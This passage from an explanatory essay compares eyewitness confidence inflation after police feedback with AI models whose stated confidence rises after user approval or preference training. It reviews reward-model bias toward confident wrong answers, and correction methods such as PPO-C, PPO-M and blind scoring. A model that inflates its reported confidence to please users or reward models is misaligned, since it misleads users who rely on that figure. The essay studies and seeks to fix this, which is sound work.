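- **The question.** The user asks either how confident the model is now or how confident it was when it answered, before the reply.
- **The earlier statement.** The model's original confidence rating is either still in the conversation or deleted, while its answer stays visible.

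The prompt would also say how often this user agrees with right and wrong answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their adviser's accuracy. That fixes the correct present confidence. With the user from the earlier example and an initial confidence of 60%, the two sides would expect roughly these results after a "yes":

| Question | If the model only updates on evidence | If the model reacts as witnesses do |
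|---|---|---|
| Confidence now | 69% | 69% or higher |
| Confidence before the reply, earlier statement deleted | 60% | Close to present confidence |
| Confidence before the reply, earlier statement visible | 60% | 60%, or slightly above |

The middle row is the key test, because witnesses barely distinguished their past from their present confidence. If the earlier statement is visible, a model can give the right figure just by reading it, so a correct answer would be little evidence about whether feedback distorts its reports.

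The task is still possible after the statement is deleted. In a standard language model, new text doesn't change the activations computed for earlier text, so the user's reply can affect how the model uses any information about confidence in those activations, but not the information itself. The model could also ignore the reply and judge the question again. If it still reports higher past confidence after a "yes" than after "Thanks", the reply has distorted its report.

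If wrong answers start with lower confidence than right ones, they will gain more present confidence from a "yes" even without any distortion. A "yes" from the example user multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5, which should raise an answer at 80% to 86% and one at 50% to 60%. The researchers should therefore also compare right and wrong answers that started with equal confidence, and check whether the AUROC of recalled confidence falls.

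A large enough sample would be easy to collect. If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 1,600 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Using the same questions in every condition would usually reduce the number of answers needed.

To find out whether preference training is responsible, the researchers would run the experiment on the same model before and after that training. If approval during training is the cause, the confidence the model reports having had should rise more after a "yes" in the trained version. In that version, it should also rise more after praise from a user than after an automatic check that reports the same result. If both versions shift equally, and the automatic check has as much effect as praise, models would share the witnesses' error but preference training would not be its source.

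## Which lineup safeguards carry over to models

Many lineup safeguards come from treating a lineup as an experiment. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998), a review for the American Psychology-Law Society, makes this comparison. The officer is the experimenter, the witness is the participant, and the hypothesis is that the suspect is the culprit. Like an experimenter, an officer who hints at the expected result will tend to get it.

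Wixted and Wells took their five pristine conditions from this work. A revision followed in 2020, and Newswise lists both Wells and Wixted among its six authors. It kept the advice on fillers, instructions, double-blind administration and confidence statements. It also advised police to interview the witness and have evidence against the suspect before any lineup, to video the whole procedure, and to avoid testing a witness twice on the same suspect or, where they can, using showups.

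Researchers have tried counterparts of some of these safeguards on models. The rest are suggestions drawn from the comparison with witnesses, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| Lineup safeguard | What it prevents | Counterpart for a model | Evidence on models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind administration | An officer steering the witness or approving the expected choice | Scoring an answer without seeing its stated confidence | Tested as part of a larger method | Fully for numbers, partly for wording |
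| Immediate confidence statement | Later events inflating the confidence a court hears | Recording confidence before the user replies, and measuring the starting checkpoint | Researchers have done both, but not as a safeguard for users | Fully within a conversation, partly across training |
| Fillers who resemble the suspect | Guesses landing unnoticed on an innocent suspect | Comparisons that include a known wrong answer | Tested on reward models; a suggestion for human raters | Partly |
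| Warning that the culprit may be absent | Witnesses picking someone because they feel they must | Permission to abstain | Tested, with mixed results | Partly |
| One suspect per lineup | A test that the witness can't fail | One unchecked answer per comparison | Suggestion | Not to ordinary training |
| No repeated tests | Familiarity from the first test passing for memory of the crime | Asking again only in a fresh conversation | Tested | Only within a conversation |
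| Video | Disputes about what the officer said or did | Complete logs | Suggestion | Fully |

### Scoring an answer without seeing its confidence

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can steer the witness towards it, or smile when the witness picks it. Wixted and Wells stress that the double-blind rule is needed even when officers are honest, because people give away what they believe without noticing. Police can get similar protection by putting the photographs in shuffled folders, or on a laptop whose screen the officer can't see.

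In preference training, the information to hide is the confidence rating. Reward models give the same answer a higher score with "Confidence: 9" than with "Confidence: 2". If developers delete the rating before scoring, the score can't depend on it. Write a response as an answer a with a stated confidence s. When the reward depends only on the answer, the optimum of preference training becomes

π(a, s) = π₀(a, s) × exp( r(a)/β ) / Z.

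For any one answer, the factor that multiplies π₀ is the same whatever confidence the model outputs. Training can therefore change how often the model gives that answer, but not how often each confidence level accompanies it. If the starting checkpoint attached "90% sure" to 30% of its "Canberra" answers, the trained model will too.

Blind scoring should therefore prevent new inflation, but it leaves existing inflation in place. That is a serious limit, since the models that Leng and colleagues trained already averaged about 94% confidence before this training. Two of their training runs nearly test blinding. Llama3-8B's average confidence on direct answers ended at about 95% when the reward model's input contained no ratings, and at 99.7% when it did. But the first run also gave Llama3-8B no practice in stating its confidence, so blinding may not account for the whole difference.

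Most answers convey confidence through their wording, which is harder to remove than a number. Developers could have another model rewrite both answers in the same neutral tone before raters compare them, then apply the raters' preference to the originals. This is only a suggestion, and raters might choose wrong answers more often without seeing the hedges, which carry some information about accuracy.

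### Two methods that also correct the confidence

Leng and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence as well as prevent it. Their method PPO-C starts with blind scoring. It removes the confidence rating from a response, has the ordinary reward model score what is left, and then adjusts the score:

r = r̂ + w (r̂ − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the score without the rating, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, which they set to 2. The term m is a running average of recent scores. After each batch of responses, m becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average score. If a response has no rating, s counts as 0.5 and the score doesn't change.

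If the running average is 1, stating high confidence increases the reward for a response that scores above 1, while stating low confidence increases it for one that scores below 1.

| Score without the rating | Final reward at "90% sure" | Final reward at "10% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This adjustment fixes the direction of the bias, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of scoring 1.5 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.5. After the adjustment, its expected score is 1.28 if it says "70% sure" and 1.40 if it says "100% sure". The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy is always to state one of the two extremes of confidence.

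The running average causes a further problem, because comparing an answer's score with the average doesn't show whether the answer is right. On easy questions, many right answers will score below the average, and on hard questions, many wrong answers will score above it.

The other method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took pairs of a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, and made two copies of each, one with a random high rating and one with a random low rating. They then trained an existing reward model further on

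loss = −log σ( R(c, high) − R(c, low) ) − log σ( R(d, low) − R(d, high) ).

The first term of the loss falls when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher with a high confidence rating than with a low one, and the second falls when it scores the rejected answer higher with a low rating. After training, the reward model did score rejected answers higher when their ratings were low, and it judged answers without ratings about as well as before. PPO-M is closer to retraining the lineup officer than to blinding the officer, because the reward model still sees the rating.

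The averages below cover Llama3-8B's direct answers on all six sets of questions. Stated confidence is again estimated by adding accuracy to ECE.

| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.5% | 94% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Trained with an uncorrected reward model that saw ratings | 53.8% | 99.7% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 92% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
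| PPO-C | 53.6% | 87% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Both methods worked mainly by lowering confidence across the board. They restored AUROC to roughly its level before training, but that level was already poor. On direct answers to school maths problems, the PPO-C model was right about 10% of the time, yet its stated confidence was still about 91%. For Mistral-7B, PPO-M reduced average ECE on direct answers to about 0.33, from about 0.41 with the uncorrected reward model, but discrimination worsened slightly, with AUROC falling from 0.54 to 0.52.

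The corrections did little harm to performance in other respects. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, Llama3-8B scored 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C, compared with 8.00 after ordinary preference training and 7.34 before it. Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparison to DPO, and report a lower ECE than standard DPO with no loss of accuracy. However, they found that MT-Bench scores tended to fall as more of the training prompts contained the same confidence instruction, so varying its wording would probably help.

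Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them easy to use but also limits them, because both teach the model to be confident in answers that the reward model scores highly or the raters prefer. If people prefer a wrong answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to give it a higher score when it is stated with high confidence. Where developers can check the answers, a Brier penalty is better, and its results were much stronger, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA.

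### Recording confidence before anyone replies

Police should ask immediately after the identification how sure the witness is, because almost everything that happens later can raise the witness's confidence. An officer running a double-blind lineup can't tell the witness that the choice was right, but a detective may do so an hour later. Smalarz points out that witnesses can also infer this themselves when the suspect is charged. A written record of the witness's confidence doesn't capture tone, so "pretty certain" could have been a statement or almost a question. The record also leaves out how good the witness thought their view was, which feedback inflates too.

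This safeguard is easy to apply to a chatbot. Software can measure the model's confidence as soon as the model answers and store the figure outside the conversation, where the user's reply can't affect it. Kumaran and colleagues did this in their experiments on advice. A developer could also take the token probabilities, or ask for ratings in several copies of the conversation that the user doesn't see.

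Preference training happens before any user asks a question, so even a model's immediate statement of confidence already reflects its effects. The equivalent safeguard is to measure confidence at the starting checkpoint, before preference training, as Leng, Xie and their colleagues did. Such measurements are the only direct way to find out what a particular round of training did to confidence.

The starting checkpoint's confidence can't be used to judge the trained model's answers, because preference training also changes the answers. Feedback changes how sure a witness claims to be about the same pick, so the witness's first statement of confidence still refers to the identification that the court is considering. Suppose that the two versions of a model give different answers to 20 of 100 questions, and that the starting checkpoint is right on 8 of those 20 and the trained model on 14. A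 well-calibrated starting checkpoint would average 40% confidence in its own answers to those 20 questions, while the trained model's answers are right 70% of the time.

Asking the starting checkpoint to rate the new answers doesn't solve this. If a question has only one right answer and the checkpoint is 80% sure of its own, it can give any other answer at most 20% without contradicting itself. It would therefore mark down every answer that training had corrected. The old measurements are useful for auditing the training if the comparison uses the same questions and reports accuracy too, but a user needs a confidence figure from the model that wrote the answer.

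### Known wrong answers

Wixted and Wells compare a lineup made up entirely of suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. Thompson's photo lineup was of this kind. Any person the witness picks is a suspect, so the choice doesn't show whether the witness was guessing. Including fillers, who are known to be innocent, can reveal a guess because a witness who picks one is clearly wrong.

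Most comparisons in preference training resemble a lineup made up only of suspects. A rater sees two answers that nobody has checked, and the one the rater picks becomes the "chosen" answer. Developers could mix in some pairs in which they know that one answer is wrong. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time when both answers are plainly worded, and 30% of the time when the wrong one sounds sure and the right one is hedged. The 20-point difference measures how far confident wording sways them, much as picks of fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, show how often witnesses guess.

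Researchers have run this kind of check on reward models. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, and Leng and colleagues found that the models often scored the worse answer higher when it carried a high confidence rating. One suggestion is to use such pairs to check human raters during training. This would work only where someone knows the right answer, and confidence may sway raters more on questions where nobody does.

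Planted errors also have to be believable. A filler who looks nothing like the culprit offers no protection, so researchers test lineups on mock witnesses. A similar check would work for a model's test questions. If people can pick the right option without reading the question, the wrong options aren't believable enough.

Weak options can also inflate a model's measured confidence, as poor fillers inflate a witness's. Suppose the right answer is missing from the list, and the model gives its favourite wrong option three times as much weight as each of three plausible alternatives. When researchers scale the weights to add up to one, the favourite gets 3/6, or 50%. If absurd options replace the alternatives, and each gets a tenth of the weight of the one it replaced, the favourite gets 3/3.3, or 91%, though the model itself hasn't changed. This effect applies only to probabilities scaled across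 a fixed list, not to the confidence a model states about a free answer.

The rule of one suspect per lineup doesn't carry over to ordinary training. Applied strictly, it would pair every unchecked answer with a known wrong one, so raters would never compare two reasonable answers. Preference training is mainly meant to teach a model which of two reasonable answers people prefer. Pairs with a planted wrong answer can therefore be only a sample of the comparisons, and they don't protect users directly, because a chatbot's wrong guesses still reach them.

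### Permission not to answer

Police tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup so that witnesses don't feel they have failed if they pick nobody. The counterpart for a model is permission to say "I don't know", together with scoring that doesn't penalize that answer.

Permission alone may have little effect on someone who has already learned to expect an answer. Wixted and Wells describe an experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues in which witnesses first heard a suggestion that the culprit would be in the lineup. The suggestion largely cancelled the effect of the later warning, so mistaken identifications became more common and witnesses were more confident in them. An officer who phones to say "We got the guy" could have the same effect.

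Training that gives no credit for "I don't know" could work like that phone call, which would explain why the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested still guessed too often when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did decline to answer when given the option, mostly on questions where their confidence had been low. So the warning has some effect on finished models, but it would probably work better if their training had also rewarded abstaining.

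### Repeated tests and showups

A witness who sees the same suspect in two lineups may recognise the face from the first lineup, as Thompson may have done with Cotton. This is the reason for the 2020 advice against repeated tests.

A model's weights don't change when it answers a question, so its answers in one conversation don't affect its answers in a new one. Repeating a question in new conversations is therefore one of the best ways to measure a model's confidence, and a rule against repeated testing would do harm. The rule does apply within a conversation, where the model can read its earlier answer. In the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a visible first answer raised confidence by 21 points. The rule also applies to test questions that appear in the training data, because the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working one out.

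The advice against showups also has a counterpart for models. In a showup, the witness judges one person alone, with no one for comparison. Asking a model "How likely is your answer to be right?" is similar. When researchers asked about each of four options separately, the models' confidence in them added up to well over 100%. Asking for a probability for every option at once would at least force the figures to add up to 100%, though it may or may not improve AUROC.

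Developers can do less to apply the advice that police should have evidence against a suspect before holding a lineup. Following that advice keeps the share of guilty suspects high, which makes every identification more trustworthy. For a model, the corresponding figure is the share of users' questions it can answer, and users decide what to ask. Developers can only measure confidence on questions similar to those users ask.

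### Keeping a full record

Video of a lineup shows whether the officer hinted or smiled, and it preserves the witness's hesitation. It also protects officers who ran a proper lineup from false complaints. For a model, the counterpart is a log of the whole conversation, including hidden instructions, along with the settings used to generate the answer and the exact model version.

Such a log can be more useful than a video, because nobody can repeat a lineup with the witness as they were that day, but a developer who has kept the model can rerun the conversation without the user's praise and compare the results. If the developer has deleted the model, they can only read the log. Developers would also need to keep the comparisons and scores from training, so that others could check whether confident wording earned more reward. Conversations are private, however, and a full log could harm users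 if it leaked.

A record may not help the people who look at it, though. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a study by Kulak and Smalarz in which some participants watched a video of the lineup as well as the testimony. The video made them more aware of the officer's hints, and participants who were more aware tended to believe the witness less. But watching the video also directly increased their belief in the witness, presumably because they took the hints as a sign that the suspect was guilty.

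### Two safeguards that failed for witnesses

If feedback inflates a witness's testimony, a court could show the jury what the witness said before the feedback. Smalarz tested this remedy in 2015 with 240 witnesses, who watched a man switch bags at an airport and then picked someone from a lineup that did or didn't include him. Half answered questions about their confidence, view and attention immediately, while a hidden camera recorded them. Some witnesses then heard "Good job! You identified the suspect." Everyone later testified on video to an interviewer who didn't know whether they had received this feedback.

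Another 162 people each watched four of the testimonies and decided whom to believe. One group saw witnesses who had made no early statement. A second group saw witnesses who had made one, but was not shown the statement itself. A third watched the testimony and then the early statement, with a note explaining that later events might have bolstered the testimony.

| Early statement | Witnesses believed, no feedback | Witnesses believed, confirming feedback |
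|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| Recorded but not shown | 44.6% | 64.5% |
| Recorded and shown | 43.5% | 56.4% |

Showing people the early statements didn't help them tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Feedback raised belief by 13 points when people saw the statements and by 20 when they didn't, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The statements did contain useful information, because the experimenters who took them had rated accurate witnesses higher than mistaken ones without knowing who was right.

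However, the experiment can't show whether making an early statement protects a witness, because feedback did no harm in the group without early statements. It neither made those witnesses more believable nor made accurate and mistaken ones harder to tell apart. Smalarz suggests two reasons for the lack of harm. In the 2014 experiment, witnesses had answered written questions immediately after the feedback, which may have made its effect last. The 2015 interview was also longer and asked for details of the event, which feedback distorts less than it distorts judgments such as how good the view was. The first explanation fits Lebensfeld and Smalarz's 2022 experiment, in which witnesses answered written questions first and feedback did make accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart.

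Other features of the design may have weakened the effect of the early statements. People saw them last, after forming an opinion, and the hidden camera's picture and sound were slightly worse. Nobody pointed out where the two accounts differed, as a lawyer would. Earlier studies with invented trial transcripts did find that people thought less of a witness whose confidence had risen, but they were more forgiving if the witness gave a plausible reason, such as having been nervous at the lineup.

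Cross-examination, the traditional way to expose such differences, can work on witnesses who have had no feedback. In a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues, hostile questioning helped people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested it on witnesses who had received feedback. All 64 of them remembered being told they were right, which real witnesses might not after months of waiting for a trial. When the interviewer asked in general terms whether the feedback might have influenced them, 65.6% conceded that it might have. The figure was 78.1% when the question was about their certainty, and 92.2% once the interviewer had described the research. Smalarz's dissertation, an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, gives 84% for witnesses who admitted that feedback might have influenced some or all of their answers.

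These admissions didn't help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. When witnesses had received feedback, people who saw only the ordinary testimony believed 64% of the accurate witnesses and 53% of the mistaken ones. People who also saw the cross-examination believed 72% and 61%, so the gap stayed at 11 points. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people don't know how strongly feedback distorts testimony, or that hearing "the officer said I was right" persuades them that the witness was right.

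Before trial, a US judge deciding whether to exclude an identification because of suggestive police conduct weighs five factors, including the witness's confidence, view and attention. Feedback can inflate the witness's account of all three, so the identifications it has distorted most may look the most reliable. A company would make a similar mistake if it let a model's answers through whenever their stated confidence was high, without testing whether training had inflated that confidence.

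### Showing a user the earlier figure

These failures suggest that adding a line such as "confidence when first answered: 60%" beneath a reply that sounds certain would not be enough. The two signals would conflict, and the user would read the more vivid one, the reply, first. A chatbot that has become more confident can also immediately give a plausible reason for the change, and jurors seem to accept such reasons.

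Steyvers and colleagues found that people do become more doubtful when the answer itself opens with "I am not sure", so it may be better to change the answer's wording to match the earlier confidence figure than to display the figure beside it. No study has compared the two. One could easily do so with Smalarz's method, by giving people the same answers in each form and measuring how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

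Wixted and Wells's proposal that courts rely only on a witness's first statement of confidence is too strict for a conversation with a model. Praise gives a witness no new memory of the crime, but a user may paste in a document that settles the question, which makes the model's later confidence the better guide. One suggestion is to measure confidence in a fresh conversation that includes the question and the document but leaves out the user's approval and the model's earlier answer. If the user's agreement is informative, as an expert's would be, developers would have to add it back as evidence and would need to know how often that user is right.

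### Adoption by police and by AI developers

Lineup reform has spread slowly and unevenly. Miller, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, counts 25 of the 50 US states with core reforms, citing a 2020 source. The Innocence Project's *Eyewitness Identification Reform in Texas* describes one of the fuller laws. Since 2011, Texas has required police to adopt blind administration, proper instructions and fillers, and confidence statements. Since 2017, a witness there can identify the defendant in court only if the jury also gets the details of every earlier identification procedure. Smalarz's results raise some doubt about how much those details help jurors, but lawyers can at least argue about them.

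Indiana passed its first eyewitness identification reform law in May 2025, according to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*. Before the bill passed, The Indiana Lawyer's *State legislation would change police lineups* reported that it required suitable fillers and an immediate record of confidence, but that legislators had removed double-blind administration. The last two safeguards belong together, because even an immediate record can be inflated if the officer who takes it knows who the suspect is. The OnPolicing Blog, which summarises a 2025 research project for police, says that agencies still have gaps in their knowledge.

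AI developers have adopted fewer of these safeguards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures for nine model families, including three with reports from 2026. Without such figures, there can be no comparison of calibration before and after preference training. The review doesn't cover models released later in 2026, so a more recent report may include calibration figures.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose making calibration a standard part of evaluation. Every benchmark result would come with a calibration score, leaderboards would add a column for it, and reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw, as they do missing basic training settings. For most existing benchmarks, this requires only a confidence figure for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right. They accept that long free-form answers are harder to score because many answers can be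 acceptable, and think researchers should work on that problem without delaying the simpler reporting. They also want developers to test the confidence that models express in words, since that is what users read.

The evidence from witnesses supports the proposal but suggests two changes to it. First, reports should include both calibration and AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful than calibration once a model is in use, but AUROC measures discrimination, and it was a loss of discrimination that left people unable to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. That loss is also much harder to undo than a uniform exaggeration, which a developer can repair by rescaling. Second, reports should give both figures for the starting checkpoint on the same questions. Outside researchers can't supply those for most leading models, because only the developers have the checkpoints.
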